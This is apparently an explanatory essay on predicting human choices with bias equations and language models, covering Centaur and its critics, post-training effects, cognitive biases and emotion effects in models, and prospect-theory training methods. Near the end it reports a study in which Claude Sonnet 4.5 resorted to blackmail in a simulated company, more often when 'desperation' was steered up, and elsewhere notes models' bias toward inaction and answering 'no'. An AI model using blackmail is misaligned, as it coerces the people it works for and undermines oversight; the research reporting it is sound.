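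A method can predict a person's moves well and still infer rewards that are nearly useless to an agent. Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls of the grid and tested how well each method predicted a person's moves in the new layout. The network that learned the planner and rewards together without starting from optimal behaviour predicted best, getting 72 per cent of an optimal person's moves right. Yet an agent that used its inferred rewards obtained only about 3 per cent of the possible reward. The exact equation predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but its rewards let an agent obtain 98 per cent of the possible reward. A designer who chose by predictive accuracy would still have picked the network.

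Designers should also compare each method with doing no inference. In the simulations with 64 candidates, any model with a log loss above 4.16 leaves the agent worse off than if it had kept its prior. With real people, designers can make this comparison only on tasks where the goal is known, such as those Ghosal and colleagues assigned to their participants. Tests with assigned goals can miss the bias that causes problems in real settings, because a walker asked to pretend that the café is worth 9 may not be tempted by an imaginary doughnut.

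## Using language models to predict human choices

All the methods so far require someone to design a planner, or at least a network structured like one. A language model may make this unnecessary. It is trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people did and why, so a designer can describe a choice in words and ask the model what a person would do. If the designer instead asks the model to choose for itself, the answer may reflect the model's own biases.

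### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt is Centaur. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wrote out each person's session from 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, which restates a problem from Kahneman and Tversky (1979) in smaller units, lottery N pays 4 points with a probability of 80 per cent and lottery U pays 3 points for certain. The text then records which key the participant pressed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama, which means they trained it further, on these transcripts to predict the recorded responses. This added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number and took about five days on one processor.

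Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by its average log loss on the participants' responses, so lower is better. The last column shows the probability that would give the same loss if it were assigned to every response.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
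| Established cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

The cognitive models were equations that psychologists had written for particular kinds of task, including a version of prospect theory and several learning rules. Centaur predicted people's choices better than these models in all but one experiment.

The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because it could adjust to a person's earlier choices in the transcript. Binz, Akata and colleagues explain in their preprint, *Centaur* (2024), that they fitted each equation with a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas researchers usually fit such equations to each person separately. For example, the walker's present bias of 0.5 leads her into the doughnut shop, but an equation using the average of 0.75 would predict that she walks past. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore come from having more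 information about each person.

Centaur also did well when the task changed. In one experiment in the training data, people fly spaceships to find treasure. In a version with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51 and the cognitive model's was 0.61. In a gambling task with three options, where the closest training experiments had two, Centaur's loss was 0.42 and the cognitive model's was 0.98. Binz and colleagues had left logical reasoning out of the training data, and on that task Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. They had no cognitive model to compare it with, because none of the equations from the other tasks applied to it.

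### What the critics object to

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating her behaviour over a whole session. Suppose the walker buys a doughnut on 50 mornings, the shop changes its recipe, and she eats at the café on the next 50. The rule "she will do what she did yesterday" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 mornings. But if the same rule had to simulate those 99 mornings from its own previous outputs, it would have her buy a doughnut every day and never switch to the café.

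*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in Centaur. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another pays out 20 per cent, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines. Another task was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, in which people have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. A purpose-built equation predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more errors than people when it played by itself.

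Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right. A simulated participant can earn a realistic score without showing the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal.

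Other critics think Centaur's predictions depend too little on the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat the cognitive models even with no task described, by exploiting patterns in the sequence of past choices. In other tasks it underperformed once they removed that sequence. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so when given only a list of the keys each person had pressed.

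The instruction to press J is weak evidence against Centaur, because the transcript then shows someone pressing other keys too, and a good forecaster should disregard the instruction at that point. The test with only the list of keys is better evidence that much of Centaur's accuracy comes from habits such as repeating or alternating responses. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it was making some use of the task. But an agent that relied mainly on the walker's past mornings would be slow to predict that a better menu at the café would change her choice.

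The most fundamental criticism is that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a theory of the mind rules out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory lets people remember long lists better than short ones, yet Centaur could learn to predict such imaginary people as readily as real ones. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways, because nothing confines it to human abilities. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models background information about one of Centaur's main tasks and got a similar fit to human choices without fine-tuning the models on those choices. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a model decides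 the way people do. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) compares Centaur to someone who reads a story about an experiment and guesses how the story continues.

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step. Their best evidence that it works on unfamiliar material, which critics have questioned, is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur's predictions were better than the original model's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. An assistant that only has to forecast where the walker will eat doesn't need a theory, but it does need to know which changes to her situation will make the forecasts fail.

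### Smaller models

Binz and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which generalised less well to unfamiliar experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) studied the effect of size more thoroughly by fine-tuning fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data.

Model size hardly affected how well the models predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments. The eight models the study compared most closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and the study's own reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524 on the same tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match that reproduction if enough parameters were added. More data of the same kind would not help much, since each doubling brought a smaller gain than the last.

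In 18 experiments from outside the training data, the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, although all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar experiments. So a small model could be enough for an assistant that always faces the same kind of choice, but an assistant that has to handle new situations needs a larger model or training on more varied experiments.

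Oh and Gobet also tested whether their models rely only on the sequence of past choices. In 27 experiments, they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but kept the choices. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had gained from fine-tuning and pushed them below chance. A model that used only past choices would not have been affected. The exact percentage is hard to interpret, because the placeholders were unlike anything in the training data and may also have disrupted the models' predictions for that reason. Still, the result is good evidence that the models use the content of most tasks, even if the sequence of choices is enough to do well on a few.

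### Do ordinary language models expect people to be rational?

Most people who simulate participants use an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT, without fine-tuning it on human choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on up to 9,831 choices between gambles, each presented to at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a person's choice, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without the reasoning, the predictions were erratic, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys rather than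 people, its answers came closer to people's real choices.

In the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what she chose, GPT-4o's conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. Like the model, people expect others to be more rational than they really are. This makes the error hard to spot, because a designer who checks whether the model's predictions sound plausible is likely to make the same mistake.

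These models are several generations old, but newer work suggests a cause that persists. Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by post-training, further training that rewards helpful and correct answers. In the 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues, post-training made models worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better predictors. The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, where post-training may replace common human errors with correct answers. The base model is therefore a better first choice for predicting people than the assistant made from it.

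Other studies from 2026 found that assistants can reproduce human biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made decisions while talking to a chatbot. The six problems tested framing and status quo bias. Before deciding, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare musicians described only in relation to one another and remember the details of the last one. This extra mental load made some of the biases stronger.

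Pilli and Nallur then gave GPT-4, GPT-5 and several open models each person's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to predict that person's decision. Accuracy varied between problems, but the models reproduced both the biases and their increase under load. The GPT-4 models did better than GPT-5, which fits the finding that the gap from post-training is widening. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a second experiment, with 1,100 people and only the three status quo problems. Models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 again reproduced the bias.

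These results need not contradict those of Liu and colleagues. The gambles involved thousands of obscure problems where the model could calculate an expected value, whereas the conversations used classic problems whose results appear in many textbooks. A model may correctly predict that people prefer to keep the job they have and still fail to predict a choice that no textbook describes. The effect of the musician puzzle is a better test because it was new, although psychologists had already reported that mental load strengthens framing effects.

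Even when a model shows the right bias, it may do so for the wrong reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, compared twelve models with a theory of how context affects shoppers. In the theory, a person values a product at

u = a × quality − b × price

and a setting that suggests pleasure, such as a farm shop, raises a relative to b. Across 140,000 product choices, such settings made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium version as settings that suggested a routine purchase. But in the ten models where the researchers could measure the weights, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and setting made the model both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The models were choosing for themselves, not forecasting people, so this is only indirect evidence about their forecasts.

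A model that raises the weight on quality and one that adds a fixed bonus to fancy products can make different predictions when quality and prices change. Suppose a fancy jam has 3 more units of quality than a plain one and costs 4 more. If the weights on quality (a) and cost (b) are both 1, a shopper buys the plain jam. If the farm shop raises a to 1.5, the extra quality is worth 4.5 and she buys the fancy one. A fixed bonus of 1.5 gives the same prediction. If the differences in quality and cost both double, the extra cost is 8. With a at 1.5, the extra quality is worth 9, so she still buys the fancy jam. With the fixed bonus, the fancy jam's advantage is only 7.5, so the model predicts she buys the plain one.

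### Language models and bias equations

To forecast the walker's choices, a designer can use a language model fine-tuned on human choices or an equation with a term for present bias.

| | Bias equation | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar tasks | Lower, at least with one set of parameters for everyone | Higher |
| Data | A few well-chosen decisions by the person | Millions of decisions by other people, and preferably some of hers |
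| New settings | Good if it includes the cause of the bias and that cause still applies | Often good, but hard to tell in advance |
| Preferences | Appear as utilities, given the equation's assumptions | Not stated anywhere |

If the doughnut shop moves to the far side of the café, anyone can use the hyperbolic equation to work out what the walker will do and why. A language model can also predict the walker's choice, but a designer can judge that prediction only by the model's record on similar changes. The equation doesn't help if nobody thought to include a relevant influence, such as a friend behind the counter, but a language model might take it into account from a sentence of description.

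Language models can also help researchers improve simpler models of choice. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties, which combines tallying with take-the-best. This rule fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, the researchers found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A weighted average of the two shortcuts, which can be written in one line, scored 71.7 and so matched Centaur.

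Oh and Gobet recommend using such models mainly to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. An equation that falls well short of that estimate is missing something. They trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

### Why prediction does not identify mistakes

Fine-tuning gave Centaur equal credit for predicting choices that people regretted and choices they were glad of, without indicating which were which. More accurate predictions would not let it distinguish them, because the same behaviour fits many different accounts of what a person wants, as the theorem on biases and preferences implies.

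Suppose a perfect predictor gives the walker a 68 per cent chance of buying the doughnut at the shop door and a 22 per cent chance of ordering it the evening before. With Boltzmann errors at a β of 0.5, these probabilities fit a woman who values the doughnut at 4 and the café at 9 and has a present bias of 0.5. They fit equally well a woman with no present bias who values the café at 9 and the doughnut at 6.5 when she orders ahead, but at 10.5 when she can smell it. We therefore can't tell from these probabilities alone whether buying the doughnut at the door is a mistake, as it is for the first woman but not for the second.

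The predictor can generate the walker's likely answers to many hypothetical choices with little effort. Researchers can then fit several explicit models to those answers and state what each model assumes about mistakes. The walker should confirm the most important answers, since they are only forecasts of what she would say. This is a better use of the predictor than asking an assistant model what she ought to do and counting every difference between its advice and her predicted choice as a mistake, which would judge her choices by the assistant's training, including any errors in it.

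### How to test a predictor

A language model should be tested on people whose choices were not used in training, and preferably on whole experiments that were not used either. Any equation compared with the model should have the same information, including each person's earlier choices. Otherwise the language model may score higher because it has seen a person's history, rather than because it better models how that person decides.

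The next step is to change the task. Renaming the options should not affect the model's predictions if it would not affect people's choices, while changing the payoffs should shift the predictions as much as it shifts people's choices. Designers therefore need to run the altered versions with people too. Orr and colleagues note that participants in Centaur's experiments often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, and that nobody has given people the text-only versions that Centaur receives. The model should also generate complete sessions from its own choices, so that it cannot pass by repeating a person's previous choice.

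Designers should compare the spread of behaviour as well as the average. Suppose half of all walkers buy a doughnut every morning and the other half never do. A model that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance gets the average right. But if it simulates 20 mornings per walker, nearly everyone buys between 5 and 15 doughnuts, which no real walker does. Pilli and Nallur point out that high accuracy can hide the opposite problem, where predictions vary too little. If 70 per cent of people keep their current job, a model that predicts "stay" for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time but exaggerates the bias towards staying.

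Describing the person in the prompt is not enough to fix this. When Binz and colleagues added details such as each participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, the effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) favours simulated participants and proposes using such details to represent individual differences, but it also says that researchers must keep checking any simulator against new human data.

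Finally, the model's training data may have described the experiment. Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised the text of their experiments. Their test for memorisation can't detect a model that has learned the result from a textbook and applies it to a reworded problem. It is safest to use an experiment that nobody had published when the model's training ended. Another option is to change a famous problem enough that people should answer differently. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. If the larger prize becomes 9,000, prospect theory with its 1992 parameters predicts that they will gamble, but a model that only repeats the known result will still predict the certain 3,000.

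## Keeping a person's biases out of the agent's own decisions

An assistant with a good predictive model of people can forecast that the walker will go into the doughnut shop. It still has to decide which route to suggest to her, and it should not decide the way she would. It needs her biases to forecast what she will do, but it should leave them out when it judges how good the result is for her and when it forms its own beliefs about the world.

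### Forecasting with a bias and deciding without it

For each action a that the agent could take, it can calculate

value(a) = Σₕ π̂(h | a) × Σₓ p(x | a, h) × û(x)

and choose the action with the highest value. Here h is what the person does in response and x is the outcome. The forecast π̂ comes from a biased planner or a language model trained on human choices. The probabilities p are the agent's own best beliefs about what will follow, and û is the person's inferred utility, without her discounting.

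Suppose the walker asks for a route to the café and follows whichever one the agent suggests, but decides for herself what to do at any shop door she passes. The main street passes the doughnut shop and reaches the café in five steps. A detour avoids the shop but takes seven steps, and the extra walking lowers her utility by 1. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so on the main street she will go in for the doughnut. The table shows how three agents value the routes.

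| Agent | Main street | Detour | Suggests | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is rational | 9 | 8 | Main street | 4 |
| Adopts her discounting | 1.20 | 1.04 | Main street | 4 |
| Models her discounting without adopting it | 4 | 8 | Detour | 8 |

The agent that assumes she is rational expects her to walk past the shop. The agent that adopts her discounting correctly forecasts that she will go in, but it also uses her discounting to judge the outcomes from the start of the street. The doughnut is then worth 1.20, as before, and the café by the detour is worth 3/8 + 6/9 = 1.04, even before subtracting anything for the extra walking. The agent therefore ranks the doughnut above the café, and its advice is as bad as if its forecast had been wrong.

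In practice the forecast will be a probability, q, that she gives in. The main street is then worth 9 − 5q, so the detour is better only when q is above 0.2. An agent that sent everyone who had ever bought a doughnut on the detour would waste the time of people who rarely give in. But the agent doesn't need a precise value for the café. If she is sure to give in, the detour is worthwhile whenever the café is worth more than 5, so the estimates of 6.8 and 12.3 that came from assuming a slightly wrong present bias would both lead to the right suggestion.

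The agent should also keep a person's biased beliefs separate from its own. Suppose wishful thinking leads her to put the chance that a doughnut will make her ill at 0.12, when it is really 0.50. The agent should use 0.12 to predict whether she will buy one and 0.50 to judge whether she should.

The formula does not determine what belongs in û. Suppose an agent can accept 100 coin-toss bets for someone, each of which wins $200 or loses $100. With the 1992 curvature and weights, an agent that adopted a loss aversion of 1.955 would refuse each bet. Accepting them all gains $5,000 on average, with less than a one in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. Even a real dislike of losses gives the person almost no reason to refuse if she will see only the final balance, but if she will watch every toss and feel every loss, her dislike belongs in û and refusing may be right.

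### How biases get into trained systems

A programmer can keep π̂ and û apart by writing them as separate functions. A trained model has no such boundary unless its training happens to create one. Human biases can reach its decisions through the text it learns to imitate, the ratings that shape its later training, and the prompt.

Pretraining rewards a language model for continuing text as people would. If most people who write about a certain bet refuse it, the accurate continuation is a refusal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that such a model can look irrational while doing what it was trained to do, because we judge it by a different standard.

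Developers then often train the model on people's comparisons between answers. A common method fits a reward r to each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and it has the same weakness. Suppose people standing at the shop door prefer the advice "go in" to "walk on" three times out of four. The fitted reward for "go in" is then ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the reward for "walk on". A model that maximises this reward will advise going in every time, even though people preferred that advice only three times out of four. If the same people compared the answers the evening before, the fitted reward might well favour walking on.

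A prompt can carry its writer's biases. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave language models probability problems with a wrong answer presented as the user's opinion. An intuitive wrong answer with no argument reduced accuracy by an average of 11 per cent, and a wrong answer with a flawed argument the researchers had written reduced it by 7 per cent. When the argument came from another model's mistaken solution, accuracy fell by 34 per cent. An assistant that consults other AI systems may therefore pick up their errors more easily than its user's.

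Even a neutral description of how people behave can change a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt reported that people favoured one of them, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between 10 units of one currency for certain and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. In 37.5 per cent of cases, they took the certain amount only if it was in the favoured currency. They still did so in 17 per cent of cases when the certain amount was 5 units, half what the lottery paid. The effect was about as strong when the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which reveals no liking for Tenits.

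In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5 was given a description of people who avoided bets with possible losses or of people who sought them out, and then made its own choices. Those choices implied a loss aversion of 1.74 after the description of loss-averse people and about 0.94 after the description of loss-seeking people. Whether the description covered 10,583 people or 43 made no significant difference.

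Finally, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, the source of the 1.955 average. GPT-4o's loss aversion rose from 1.09 without the abstract to 1.79 with it, even though the paper presents loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction to losses, which a reader who wanted to choose well might take as a warning. At 1.09, GPT-4o would accept a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. At 1.79, it would refuse even a toss that wins $6 or loses $4, giving up an average gain of $1. Qwen2.5's loss aversion reached only 1.17 with the abstract.

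The prompt in this last experiment told the models to use only the information provided, so some of the change may come from following that instruction. The experiment with described participants had no such instruction and is better evidence of copying. Both models date from 2024. The copying was also fairly easy to reduce. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, it copied the bias only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying did not lower its expected winnings.

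These results suggest a risk in building the separated design from a single language model. An assistant that reads a profile of the walker's weaknesses to forecast her lunch may start to plan lunch with the same weaknesses. A simple precaution is to make the forecast in one session and pass only the probabilities to another session, which makes the decision. A designer can also use two different models. Post-training makes language models somewhat worse at predicting people, so a base model could make the forecast and a post-trained model could make the decision.

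### Which biases language models have now

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing even when acting would do more good. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

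Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas based on posts to an internet forum. The human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The tendency to say "no" probably has little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks and found the reverse. Changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

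Researchers disagree about where such biases come from. Cheung and colleagues attribute them to fine-tuning as a chatbot, after comparing versions of Llama 3.1 with and without it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute them mainly to pretraining. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. The pattern also held for two other pretrained models.

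The similarity was modest. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and sorting them by instructions scored 0.03. Fine-tuning also had large effects on individual biases. One is the tendency to let a conclusion's believability influence judgements of whether it follows logically. On valid arguments, fine-tuning raised T5's score for this bias from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

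Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues compared the effects of two sets of instructions, so the studies mostly address different questions. Fine-tuning may bring out a bias whichever instructions it uses, and pretraining influences which biases appear. A developer therefore can't rely on cleaner instructions and has to test the finished model.

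When Avena and colleagues repeated such tests, newer models mostly no longer made the classic errors on the textbook problems. The team then disguised well-known paradoxes without changing the mathematics, and performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average. Across 20 counterintuitive problems, 16 model versions averaged 59 per cent, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84 per cent. The average on ordinary textbook exercises was 96 per cent.

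One of their problems changes the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host, who knows what is behind them, opens another. In this version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep that the host cannot tell from the other. The host deliberately opens a door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had an even chance of revealing either sheep. The contestant's door therefore hides the golden sheep with probability 2/3, and she should stay. Several models advised switching, which is the right answer to the original puzzle. This error comes from familiarity with a famous problem, so a test for human biases alone could miss it.

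Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used a method that can detect both human and non-human errors. Each of 30 management scenarios came in a neutral version and one with something added that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The score is

s = k × (average answer with the addition − average answer without it)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If the irrelevant number moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.2.

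Across seven models, only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as it does in people. Framing reliably shifted them in the opposite direction, and loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a failing project also leaned that way. The irrelevant additions still moved answers by around a quarter of the scale in most models. A model may recognise the trick and overcorrect, but the experiment cannot show this.

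Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts, but this was a weak test for some models. For example, GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, although five are too few to rule out chance.

By contrast, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent with the axioms of expected utility. Its tasks included lotteries, where reasoning lets a model calculate expected values. A management scenario offers nothing to calculate, which may be why reasoning helped less there.

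Shopping is somewhere in between, since prices are exact but quality is a matter of judgement. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the average model chose the premium product 36 per cent more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account, although the buyer would keep any unspent money either way. An assistant that spends people's money could make this mistake many times a day. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made choices less sensitive to such cues.

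A model can also match people's overall behaviour for reasons that differ from theirs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a gambling task that 747 people had also done. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people. But when the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, they found that GPT-4.1 gave losses less weight than gains and chose more consistently than people did. Its gambling rate alone would have suggested that it shared people's attitude to risk.

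Losing a human bias can have drawbacks. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, a café may be empty because it is raining or because the food is bad. Learning that it is raining should make bad food seem less likely, since the rain already explains the empty tables. People adjust too little, and most models adjusted more. But most models also treated the causes named in the problem as nearly the only ones, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. Real situations usually have these, so an agent that reasons like this might conclude that the walker gave in to temptation when in fact a friend had waved to her from the shop.

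### Emotion in the agent's decisions

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotion changes a model's choices, mainly using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With reasoning switched on and no emotion in the prompt, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When told to be angry, it sometimes gambled even though the certain amount was worth more.

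This effect is in the same direction as in people but much larger, and some of it is probably play-acting. The paper illustrates this with a model that works out that the gamble is better, then avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. The researchers therefore also induced emotions without words, by adding a pattern associated with each emotion to the model's internal activity. Fear then made the model more cautious by degrees, and it still gambled more when the gamble paid more, as frightened people do. These effects were smaller and less reliable than those induced with words.

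Users seldom tell an assistant to feel afraid, but they often tell it about things that would make a person angry. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this situation. They had models write a short scene that would evoke an emotion without naming it, then play the Iowa gambling task, in which players learn which decks of cards to avoid, with the scene still in the conversation. They used four small open models with three designs for remembering and reflecting on past draws.

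On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well the models played, but anger made a difference in some combinations of model and design. One version of Qwen2.5 settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition, while GPT-oss-20b, with the same design, settled later. With so many combinations, a few differences would appear by chance, and because the effects went in opposite directions, designers can't apply one general correction. The practical course is to test the model and design that people will use.

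*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a study of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, and could strengthen or weaken them. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and doing the opposite lowered it to zero.

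The Anthropic researchers call these states "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this name goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act for as long as the episode lasts. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in the model, only learned representations of what emotion words mean, which influence its output as any other part of the context does. Their objection to the name is reasonable, but it matters less for the safety of the agent's decisions, because a representation that can triple the rate of blackmail needs monitoring either way.

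*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also reports that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. An assistant needs this separation to register that the walker is angry without acting angrily itself. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion overlap with those the researchers extracted from stories about other people. The model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to depict a desperate character and to produce its own behaviour, which would let emotions in the text affect its decisions.

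A designer can reduce this risk by rewriting an emotional message as a plain list of options and consequences before the agent decides. The list should keep what the emotion reveals about the person's interests. If the walker is furious that the café was closed yesterday, the agent should learn that the café matters to her and that it needs to check the opening hours.

### Building human distortions in on purpose

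Some researchers have put human distortions into AI systems deliberately. *KTO* (2024) bases a training method on prospect theory. It starts from answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer, r measures how much more probable the model in training makes it than a reference version of the model does, on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out a scaling constant, the value of an answer is

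v = λ_D × σ(r − z₀) for good answers

v = λ_U × σ(z₀ − r) for bad answers

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and z₀ is the reference point, an average of r. Raising r for a good answer from z₀ to z₀ + 1 adds 0.23λ_D to its value, and raising it from z₀ + 2 to z₀ + 3 adds only 0.07λ_D, so improvements count for less the further they are from the reference point. If λ_U is larger than λ_D, training puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on producing good ones, which is the counterpart of loss aversion.

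KTO leaves out probability weighting. Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Kawin Ethayarajh added it in *Humanline* (2025) to explain why "online" training, in which a model keeps producing new answers for scoring, works better than cheaper "offline" training on a fixed set. They argue that online training happens to match people's distorted perception of probability, and that offline training can include the same distortion. Their method regularly updates the reference version of the model and sets uneven limits on how far a single step can change the probability of an output.

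Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that, on instruction-following tasks, a model with ordinary offline training beat GPT-4 Turbo a little over 15 per cent of the time. A model trained with the new method beat it about 25 per cent of the time, as often as one trained online. In mathematics, the method matched the 59 per cent accuracy of online training while collecting new samples 64 times less often. The researchers say this pattern appeared in their experiments but may not hold elsewhere, and they accept that prospect theory is only one possible explanation. Keeping the reference version recent and limiting the size of each step could also help training for ordinary technical reasons.

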